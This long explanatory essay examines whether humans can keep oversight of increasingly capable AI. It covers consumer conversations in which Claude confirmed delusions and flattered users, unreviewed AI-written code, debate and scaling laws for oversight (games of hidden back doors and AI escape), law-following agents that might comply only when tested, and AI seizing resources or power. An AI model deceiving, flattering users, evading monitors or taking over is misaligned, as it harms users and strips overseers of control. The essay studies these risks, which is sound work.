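Outside work, most people who consult an AI model have no duty to check anything. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. When the paper appeared, two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

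Sharma and colleagues count someone as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower someone in one of these ways. To protect privacy, they used Claude models to screen and rate the conversations. In a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

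Severe cases were rare. Claude seriously risked distorting someone's picture of reality, such as by confirming a delusion or inventing information, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. A moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software, which make up about 40% of use.

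In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users confronted supposed conspirators or ended relationships. Most showed no regret and kept believing, so they couldn't have corrected the error themselves. Others sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could count only people who returned to the same conversation and said what had happened.

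Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than usual. Developers use such ratings in training, so a system could learn to tell people what they want to hear. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with this potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise may reflect a change in who gave ratings, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. In all these cases people were misjudging their own lives, about which they have far more independent evidence than they have about a ministry or an automated factory.

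### More code than anyone can read

Even skilled, alert people can check only a limited amount of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

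By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The typical change also nearly doubled in length, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared each person's output before and after they started using AI, and estimated that AI itself multiplied output by about 1.5, though other methods gave smaller figures. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI.

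The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while about half still got a human's approval without comment. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

The total number of pull requests also grew, to about 310 for every 100 the company had before the goal. On that scale, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing. But the number that no human had reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

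The code did not become obviously worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the AI reviewers do the job well, or much of the earlier human review had caught little. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, and that code can become hard to maintain long before anyone has to undo it. The company is also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. It measured success by the number of pull requests, which captured the extra output but not who had checked it.

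### Debate between AI systems

If people can't read everything, they can ask AI systems to point them to what matters. Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker judges, often with AI help, supervise systems more capable than themselves. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one of the best known, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who could not have found the answer alone, and each gets a reward for winning. Debate's proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

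Suppose an AI system reports a ministry's total spending from an account with 1,024 entries, and a citizen has time to check only one receipt. A second system earns a reward for exposing a mistake. The first system must give a subtotal for each half of the account, and the citizen checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the second system picks a wrong one. The first system then splits that half again. After ten rounds a single entry is left, and the citizen compares it with its receipt. If all the first system's figures are correct, the second system cannot lead her to a false entry.

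This works because the question breaks into smaller ones, the rival system knows where the mistake is and has a reason to reveal it, and the citizen can judge the last step. But two copies of one model might share a mistake or cooperate to hide it. Many questions also don't break down so neatly. If the systems disagree about whether a hospital reform was fair, there may be no evidence, such as a receipt, that she can check to settle it.

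Experiments with human judges have been encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a story that the judges were not allowed to read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Software confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that nobody could fake. The judges would also have understood the story if they had read it, whereas people overseeing a very capable AI system might not understand the evidence even if they could see all of it.

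Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen grows. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from misbehaving. In the first, the opponent hides a back door in a program and the overseer inspects the code. In the second, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company. The third is the party game Mafia, in which villagers look for a killer among them, and the fourth is debate, with the judge as overseer.

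They gave each model a rating for each role using the Elo formula from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here H is the opponent's rating in the game and G is the overseer's. The overseer has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance if the opponent is rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by people voting on which of two models gave the better answer.

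A weak overseer can try to cross a large gap in stages, by vetting a slightly stronger system that vets an even stronger one. Suppose the game gives the overseer a 400-point rating advantage when both sides have equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a side's rating. An opponent with 400 points more general ability cancels that advantage, so the overseer wins half the time. With two stages of 200 points, it wins each stage about 76% of the time and both about 58% of the time. With four stages of 100 points, the chance falls to 52%, because every stage has to succeed.

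Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of stages for each game, overseers would succeed against an opponent 400 points more capable 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% in the back-door game and 13.5% in Mafia. The figure for debate is 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. Success falls further as the capability gap grows.

These are projections from trends in single games, and nobody ran the chains of oversight. The models are from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Some of the details are more hopeful than the totals. More capable judges did better at debate on three of the four sets of questions, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. More capable models wrote more working back doors, but those were no better hidden. Developers might therefore be able to choose forms of oversight in which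 greater ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

Oversight methods would need very high success rates, because they have to work for every new generation of AI. If each generation has a chance p of escaping control for good, the chance of still having control after n generations is (1 − p)^n. At a 10% risk per generation, that chance falls below 50% after seven generations. At a 1% risk, it falls below 50% after 69 generations.

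*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. When the AI reviewers raised a point that no human reviewer had made, it was correct 81.8% of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. One AI reviewer therefore adds something new to a human panel, but a second or third adds less than another person would. The test relied on experts to recognise correct criticisms, which they might not be able to do for work well beyond their own.

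### Proofs that nobody has understood

In mathematics, people can be sure that a result is right even if nobody can follow the argument. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is much easier than finding those two factors, and the check works no matter who found them. Theorems can be checked in a similar way if somebody writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, one rule allows the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". A small program called a kernel checks each step and rejects the whole proof if any step breaks a rule.

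The checker needs no insight, and it is as reliable on the millionth step as on the first. People have to trust only the kernel, the computer that runs it and the basic assumptions. Many experts can inspect a small kernel and independently write a second one to confirm its results. Persuasive arguments cannot make the checker accept an invalid step, even if they come from an AI system far more capable than any mathematician.

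In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Scientific American reported that experts spent days on an earlier OpenAI paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which ran to nearly 250 pages. If the October manuscripts are as long on average as each of the ten results in that paper, reading them all would mean reading about 18,000 pages.

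In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI says that people wrote the manuscripts for the ten earlier results with the model's help, and that the model then translated the arguments into Lean. Anyone can download those proofs and run the checker. This is a big improvement on February, when OpenAI presented attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and conceded that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

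People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist to be exceptions. A careless or dishonest translation could make a hard problem trivial in the same way. But reading one statement is far easier than reading hundreds of pages of proof, and a mathematician who could never have found the proof can often check that the statement is right.

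Checking that a proof is valid also leaves out much that mathematicians care about. Scientific American reports that experts found two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and no proof checker tests for that. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success, so readers can infer little from the proofs about how reliable the model is. A theorem that nobody understands may also be hard to build on, even if it is certainly true.

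Few questions about society can have a checker like this. To prove that a hospital reform shortened waiting times, an AI system would need true data about patients, and a proof cannot establish that its own data are true. It would also need an exact definition of waiting, and the trick with the "under review" category relied on how waiting was defined. People don't agree on which assumptions to start from when judging whether the reform was fair.

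Parts of such questions can still be easy to check. A computer can confirm that a budget adds up, or that a timetable never puts one nurse in two wards at once. People can score an AI system's forecasts, though they may wait years for the results. In an election with paper ballots, officials can compare a random sample with the reported result, and if one candidate is ten points ahead, several hundred ballots are usually enough to confirm the winner. This works however complicated the counting software is, because the voters marked the paper themselves. But checking the ballots can't show whether the winner's tax policy was a good one.

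## Whether laws and norms would still protect people

An audit of paper ballots can show who won an election, but a president who lost leaves office only if enough people are willing to make him. Patel was relying on people to enforce the rules in this way when he told Joe Carlsmith that he expects the US government to protect him whatever its motives. Even if nobody involved cared about Patel, an official who wanted to seize his house would need a judge to sign the order, a sheriff to carry it out and colleagues to look away, and she would risk her job and perhaps prison.

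Carlsmith agreed that people live comfortably with others whose values differ from theirs, but he thought the differences become more worrying when somebody could grab a "ring of power" and control everyone else. The case for relying on institutions therefore depends on whether they could still restrain AI systems much stronger than any person.

### Shared law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks laws and norms might still protect people. In *Prefer Law to Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would look for low prices, people they liked and safety from theft, and few would study surveys of the inhabitants' beliefs. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way. As long as robots are not much more capable than people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once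 robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to offer and will mostly need robots to respect their property. He expects that in a very rich world even a modest "retirement income" would buy a comfortable life.

Hanson's argument depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people. If robots need property rights to trade with one another, they have a reason to preserve those rights. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that people may have something to fear from robots and that robots' values may matter. He wants people and robots to live among each other, so that many alliances include both.

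*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives a reason why the strong might not simply make an exception for people. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. A would-be robber has to recruit a majority, measured by power, before anyone reports him, and each recruit risks punishment just for not reporting him. Recruits also have to consider that a majority that has robbed one minority may later rob another.

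How much that last worry could protect people depends partly on their share of total wealth. Suppose 90 AI systems and ten people are equally rich. If the AI systems could take everything from the people at no cost, each would become about 11% richer. But an AI system would do better to leave the people alone if it thought that robbing them gave it more than a one-in-ten chance of losing everything in the next robbery. In general, the risk has to be greater than the victims' share of total wealth. If people owned only 1% of everything, a risk of just over 1% would be enough to deter the robbery.

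AI systems would see no such risk if they were sure that only people would be robbed. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore warns against any obvious line where the law might stop applying, such as separate laws for humans and robots. The hope is for a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship between them, so that nobody could predict who would side with whom. But the difference between people and software is already a very obvious line. The argument also requires many independent agents. Three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover far more easily than millions of agents with the same combined power, and millions of copies of three models might behave more like three agents than like millions.

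Existing societies can't show how well this would work, because people who obey the law also have some compassion for each other. Nobody robs the elderly as a group, but the reason could be the law, sympathy, or a wish to look decent.

### Contracts with AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems a reason of their own to keep the peace. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that a capable system with even partly different goals would have a reason to resist, and that people would then have a reason to strike first.

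They illustrate this with invented payoffs. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have got by leaving each other alone.

Threatening the AI system with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down is hard to believe, since people would have to give something up to keep the promise and could later break it. A contract not to destroy each other would also be unreliable, because a serious breach might leave no court and nobody to sue.

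Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court can enforce a deal of that size. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized, and both can go on trading.

This sum treats a deal in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that without this assumption, trading would generally just take more deals to be worthwhile, but if later deals are worth sufficiently less, no number of them is enough. Suppose that after each deal there is a chance q that trade ends for good, perhaps because AI no longer needs anything from people. The expected value of trading is then 3/q, which exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, that is about a 20%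 chance each year that trade ends. If q were 0.1%, trading would be worth 3,000, which is less than attacking. The payoffs are made up, so the exact thresholds mean little, but they show that an AI system's willingness to keep the peace may depend on how long it expects people to be useful.

Salib and Goldstein think people could stay useful for longer than most expect, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable work. An accountant would need a full hour but charge only $300, so she hires the accountant. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, however much better it was at the job. But an AI system short of energy would compete with people for something they need to live. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write,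 its incentive would be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

War also destroys resources, which gives even a strong AI system some reason to bargain. In another of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both would gain from any peaceful split that gave each more than that. Bargaining protects people less if the sides are unequal. An AI system with a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of resources could expect 98% from fighting, so it would accept peace only if people kept no more than about 2%. In an economy a hundred times as large as today's, that would still be twice as much as people have now, but their share would depend on how much the AI system expected to lose by fighting.

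Some evidence suggests that trade helps keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all of this evidence concerns dealings between humans, who, unlike AI systems, need food.

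They admit that peace isn't guaranteed even in their model. If each side expects the other to attack, both will still attack, so they want people to grant the rights early, as a sign of good faith that requires a sacrifice. They also want to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Because a breach might do no immediate harm, the fine would depend on how much power the system could have gained from it, and somebody would have to notice the breach and collect the fine.

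### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems cared about obeying the law, people would not have to remain useful to them to be protected. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require developers to design agents for high-stakes work, especially in government, to refuse illegal orders. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen", and think a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny. Under the proposal, automated police could refuse illegal orders, as human police have been able to do.

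Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines mostly translated a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant statute, follow changes in the law and consult a lawyer about a hard case. They think following the law matters most for agents working in government, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits after they break the law.

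O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights. They write that people should blame the stabber for a stabbing, not the knife, but that if a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this separation of duties from full legal personhood the proposal's central innovation. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a shameful precedent in the law of slavery, which they reject as a model, and they leave open whether AI agents should eventually have rights. Giving people rights and AI agents only duties would also draw the kind of line between them that *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against.

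O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect agents to follow the law by default. Developers would have to train them to, and a capable agent might behave lawfully only when it suspected it was being tested. An agent that reliably followed the law would also follow bad laws. If a legislature lawfully abolished a benefit or raised a tax, the agent would carry out the change. Such a change could do more harm to people who depend on the state for their income than an illegal order would.

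*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says governments should verify that AI agents obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any power. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a later report by 32 people including Salib, describes such agents as a "plausibly desirable" form of AI.

### The case against relying on the law

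The argument that laws would not be enough has three premises:

1. A law protects people only if someone can detect breaches of it and is able and willing to enforce it.
2. People have been able to secure this protection because rulers needed their labour and obedience.
3. After a handover, AI systems do both the detecting and the enforcing.

If all three are true, a handover could leave the text of the law unchanged but make the protection it gives people depend on the AI systems.

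People obey many laws that nobody enforces, so the premise about enforcement is slightly too strong. Salib and Goldstein discuss the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's finding that neighbours in close-knit communities settle many disputes through reputation and informal norms, with little help from the law. But these norms also work only if someone notices when a neighbour breaks them. Salib and Goldstein add that formal law becomes vital when strangers deal with each other at a distance, as they would in an economy full of AI agents.

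The premise is most convincing when the state itself breaks the law. In three well-known cases, officials used software to take money from people who owed nothing, or to prosecute them, while the courts were open and the laws remained in force.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly totals, so the software divided each total by 26. If a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lived on benefits, with no other income, for the rest, the software would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. It would treat her truthful reports as false and demand money back unless she could produce old payslips. Officials had pursued about 20,000 such discrepancies a year before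 the scheme, and at its height Robodebt pursued that many in a week.

An Australian federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging probably had no legal basis. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that a debt calculated this way was invalid. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and it kept averaging other people's incomes for more than two and a half years. It stopped in November 2019, after Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case that it could not defend. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

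Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and laid off about a third of its staff. When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, MiDAS could send the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treat a failure to reply as fraud. Claimants had to repay the disputed sum plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a dispute over $5,000 could become a debt of $25,000, which the state could take from wages and tax refunds. By August 2015 the agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people. In a state review of 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. A later review of cases in which staff had played some part put the error rate at 44%, so human involvement seems to have helped but still left many mistakes.

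Claimants' lawyers and a university law clinic noticed that their clients' cases were similar, and a federal lawsuit in 2015 pressured the agency to stop fully automated findings of fraud. The state's auditors criticised the system the following year. It took until 2022 for Michigan's highest court to settle that the victims could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution.

The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, began to show false shortfalls in branch accounts soon after its introduction in 1999. The Post Office made the people who ran the branches pay the difference and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. By 2015, prosecutors had used Horizon data to convict more than 900 people. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office held most of the evidence. The Post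 Office told many who called for help that nobody else was having problems.

The magazine Computer Weekly published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009, and independent accountants found faults in the Horizon system in 2013. A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates won in the High Court in December 2019, two decades after the Post Office introduced Horizon. Most of the convictions still stood in January 2024, when a television drama caused a public outcry, and Parliament quashed them in a single act that May.

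In all three cases, people eventually found the error and forced the institution to admit it. Most of them were outsiders, such as lawyers, journalists, accountants or volunteers, who found the error by comparing the experiences of victims who each knew only their own. They also had courts that could order a government to produce documents. This is encouraging, but the list would not include a scheme whose victims never found each other.

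The error in Robodebt can be understood in a minute, and Horizon, though much larger, was still software that accountants and engineers could investigate. The cases don't show that people could find an error in a system whose reasoning they could not follow. They also don't show that AI would make such failures worse, since officials ignored their own lawyers and the Post Office kept prosecuting people despite evidence that Horizon had faults. An AI system that read every tribunal ruling might have told ministers in 2017 that the debts were unlawful. But ministers already had reason to know, so telling the victims would have helped more.

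### When rulers no longer need people

The idea of gradual disempowerment rests on the premise about labour and obedience. David Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". He added that once people are not needed, governments may see unemployed citizens with time to protest as a nuisance and want to control them.

Duvenaud suggests that people might become a "useless head of state". Like a constitutional monarch, they could legally own everything but decide almost nothing. He also compares them to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections when industry began, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He thinks the aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. This is a fairly mild precedent, since most aristocrats kept their lives and many kept their houses.

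After a handover, people could also lose their property even if the courts respected their rights. Duvenaud imagines a family living on an acre of land that others in the economy come to regard as a criminal waste, since the same resources could run millions of digital minds. Suppose the land is worth $100,000 and the yearly tax is 1% of its value, or $1,000. If demand from data centres raises the value to $10 million, the tax rises to $100,000, and a family that cannot pay has to sell. The sale would make them rich at first, but they would need another home, and land everywhere might be just as expensive. Hanson's retired humans would therefore need a say in what the law was, as well as AI systems that obeyed it.

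*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies a similar argument to investment. Companies and governments pay for schools, hospitals and training partly because healthy and skilled people earn them a return. If AI gives a better return, they have less reason to spend on people. Courts that hear ordinary people's complaints are a similar expense. Drago and Laine do not think this is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and want control of AI to be spread widely while people still have the influence to demand it.

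Societies protect some weak groups, including many people whose labour they don't need, but in each of the following cases somebody with power has a reason to keep the law in force. Pensioners keep their homes, but they vote, and nearly every worker expects to become a pensioner. Courts enforce the wills of the dead, who have living heirs. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign residents and companies often have secure contracts and property without being able to vote, but a country that robbed foreign companies would lose their business. AI systems may have no such reason to protect people, since they will never become human the way workers become pensioners.

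People might keep some bargaining power even if their work were worthless. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an attack could be made too risky by an off switch that worked only some of the time, or by a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI systems far more than people. Such a deterrent could also be triggered by accident. It would be a poor remedy for ordinary injustices, such as a wrongly calculated benefit, because they are too small to justify shutting down the world's chip factories.

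The premise that people were protected only because they were needed is partly right. Other things have protected them too, but these have mostly relied on other people's sympathy, self-interest or votes.

### Laws that AI systems enforce

The premise that AI systems would do all the detecting and enforcing is true almost by definition if the handover is complete, but a partial handover leaves some of that work to people. A country could automate its tax office and lower courts but keep human judges who can order the software to change, journalists who can demand records, and police who can enter a data centre. The three scandals suggest that fairly few such people can matter a great deal, as long as victims can reach them and officials have to obey them.

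The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey doubt that institutions relying on AI can keep such people. Their essay *How AI Destroys Institutions*, posted on the research site SSRN, argues that courts, universities and the free press adapt because people inside them question the rules, take risks and persuade each other. In their view, AI erodes expertise, cuts decisions short and isolates people from one another, and so is likely to destroy these institutions. This claim is too sweeping. The Pakistani judges who had an AI assistant resolved more cases, and the Post Office suppressed doubts about its software without help from AI. But a legal text can't supply the kind of people Hartzog and Silbey describe. Carney could rule against the government because he had the expertise to see that the debts were unlawful and a job that let him say so.

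AI systems could take over that role too. In a day, one might compare every benefit decision in the country, find the 433,000 people with the same complaint and file a case for them all, a job that took Australians four years. If several such systems answered to different owners, each might have a reason to expose the others. An AI court trained to follow the law might also rule against the government more readily than a human judge who hoped for promotion. People would then be better protected than they are now.

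But that protection would depend on the AI systems being honest and following the law. Patel argued that he doesn't need to know the government's motives because the people in it restrain one another. If AI systems filled all those positions, he would need some reason to believe that they would also restrain one another, and do so for his benefit. Salib and Goldstein suggest a possible reason, that AI systems would gain from trading with him, but this fails if he has nothing to sell. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest training, which would have to shape what the systems are disposed to do when nobody can punish them. Relying on institutions was supposed to make alignment less important, but after a complete handover the institutions would work only if alignment had succeeded.

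So it matters when these systems are tested. Today, a government can test an AI welfare officer by telling it to collect debts that a human lawyer knows are unlawful, and refuse to deploy the system if it obeys. Once AI systems also employ the lawyers, choose the test cases and report the results, a system that had stopped protecting people could still pass.

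## Whether a well-run society needs human understanding

Suppose alignment succeeds, and AI systems run the ministries and courts, test one another honestly and pay every benefit on time. People are healthier and richer than their parents were, and no AI system is working against them. But people no longer understand how their society is run, so they could not explain why things go well or notice if something began to go wrong. If government matters only for its results, they have lost very little.

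### Danaher's argument

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that something would be missing even if the results were good. Algocracy is his neutral term for government in which algorithms structure and constrain people's part in public decisions. He is not writing about machines that seize power. A tax office is already partly algocratic if software picks whom to audit and officials carry out the audits.

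Most critics of such systems complain that they collect personal data in secret. Danaher worries more that people cannot understand the grounds for the decisions. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's ability to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

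Legitimacy is what entitles a public body to force its decisions on people. A tax office and a protection racket both demand money, but normally only the tax office has a right to it. On a purely instrumental view, legitimacy comes from good results, while on a purely procedural view it depends only on how officials reach their decisions. Danaher finds both extremes odd, because someone who cared only about results might approve of mistreating witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and someone who cared only about procedure might approve of a respectful hearing that led to a terrible decision. He thinks that results and procedure both matter and that people may have to trade one against the other.

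He also says the first premise requires taxpayers to know more than that the software picks likely evaders. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they need not follow every calculation. If they can't, he thinks, the state fails to respect them as moral equals.

To show how understanding can disappear, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each new item to any shelf with space. Very different products end up side by side, and the company wastes less and fills orders faster. The workers know what the system is for, but they can find an item only if an algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that, through a series of sensible improvements, people could lose understanding of public offices in the same way. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers cannot explain, and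 each new program depends on many others.

The demand for comprehension is the weaker part of the argument. Few voters today could say how their tax office chooses whom to audit, so under a strict version of the demand, existing governments would be illegitimate too. Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise people should stop making if they can. But if present governments are legitimate enough despite this compromise, legitimacy must come in degrees. The argument then shows that algocracy has a drawback, which better results or fairer treatment might outweigh.

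### Resisting algocracy or living with it

Danaher doubts that refusing to use these systems would work, because the technology is everywhere and often goes unnoticed. He also doubts that refusing would be right. A short-staffed tax office, for example, can use software to find evasion that its officials would miss, and the money pays for public services. Software may also be fairer. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that privileged people may dislike automated profiling because human officials are biased in their favour, but he does not endorse it, since programmers can build in their own biases. *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, a later reply to Danaher, also finds good reasons for governments to use algorithms, although it argues that the threat to legitimacy has troubling implications for social justice.

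Danaher is not much more hopeful about keeping the systems and finding a role for people. The law could require human review of important decisions, but a reviewer cannot check the decisions of a system too complex for anyone to follow. If only experts can follow it, citizens and judges have to believe what the experts tell them, and algocracy becomes epistocracy, or rule by those who know most.

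Drugs or brain implants might bring ordinary citizens up to the experts' level, but they would not enable anyone to follow a system that draws on billions of data points. Danaher sees more promise in combining such enhancements with a law that limits governments to systems the most capable people can understand. But these enhancements do not exist, and the law would have powerful opponents. He also considers letting citizens film and record the authorities. A claimant could then prove what an official told her, but she could not find out why an algorithm rejected her claim.

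Another of Danaher's options, giving each citizen a personal AI assistant to explain the systems that affect her, has become much more practical since 2016. He objects that companies and governments would still have far more data, and that most people would have to trust whoever built their assistant. He also thinks assistants might make people more passive. At the time, the people who understood chess best did not make the best human-computer chess teams, because they were too inclined to overrule the machine. A citizen who did best by always taking her assistant's advice would benefit from good decisions but have no real part in making them.

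Some philosophers would argue that an AI assistant is part of its user's mind, just as a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Danaher answers that a person who uses a calculator gets the right result without consciously understanding the steps, and he thinks taking part in public decisions requires conscious understanding.

The chess example is less worrying if citizens can keep the choice of goals. Chess players all want to win, so a player who defers to the computer gives up only the choice of moves. Citizens disagree about what to aim for. A woman who cannot check a forecast about hospitals can still say that she would accept slightly worse care to keep a hospital in her village. But to choose sensibly, she needs to know roughly how much worse the care would be, and she depends on the forecast for that.

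### Why knowing best may not be enough

Danaher modelled his argument on the work of David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University. Estlund rejects the argument that political questions have better and worse answers, a few people know the better ones, and so those few should rule. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), many democrats deny that there are right answers or that only a few people know them. Estlund instead denies that those who know the better answers should therefore rule. His objection is the relevant one here because the AI systems are supposed to know best.

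Estlund explained it in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. He called the step the "expert/boss fallacy" and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best gave someone the right to rule, people could settle whether Catholics had that right just by deciding whether they were correct. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. In *Knowing and Ruling* (2006), Estlund conceded that his "morally wise mother" might do better than the economists, but that would not entitle her to rule either.

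In his view, expertise justifies power only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, could accept the claim to expertise. Economists fail this test because a reasonable citizen might suspect that educated people share some trait that distorts their moral judgement, even if nobody has identified it. An AI system could fail for the same reason, because a reasonable citizen might suspect, even mistakenly, that it had picked up a slant from its developer.

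Caplan answered in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too. A majority that imposes a tariff is bossing consumers, he argued, and a panel of economists that blocked the tariff would be protecting them. He also argued that if it is arrogant to rule others because one knows better, it must be more arrogant to rule them without knowing better. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he added that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Thomas Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government.

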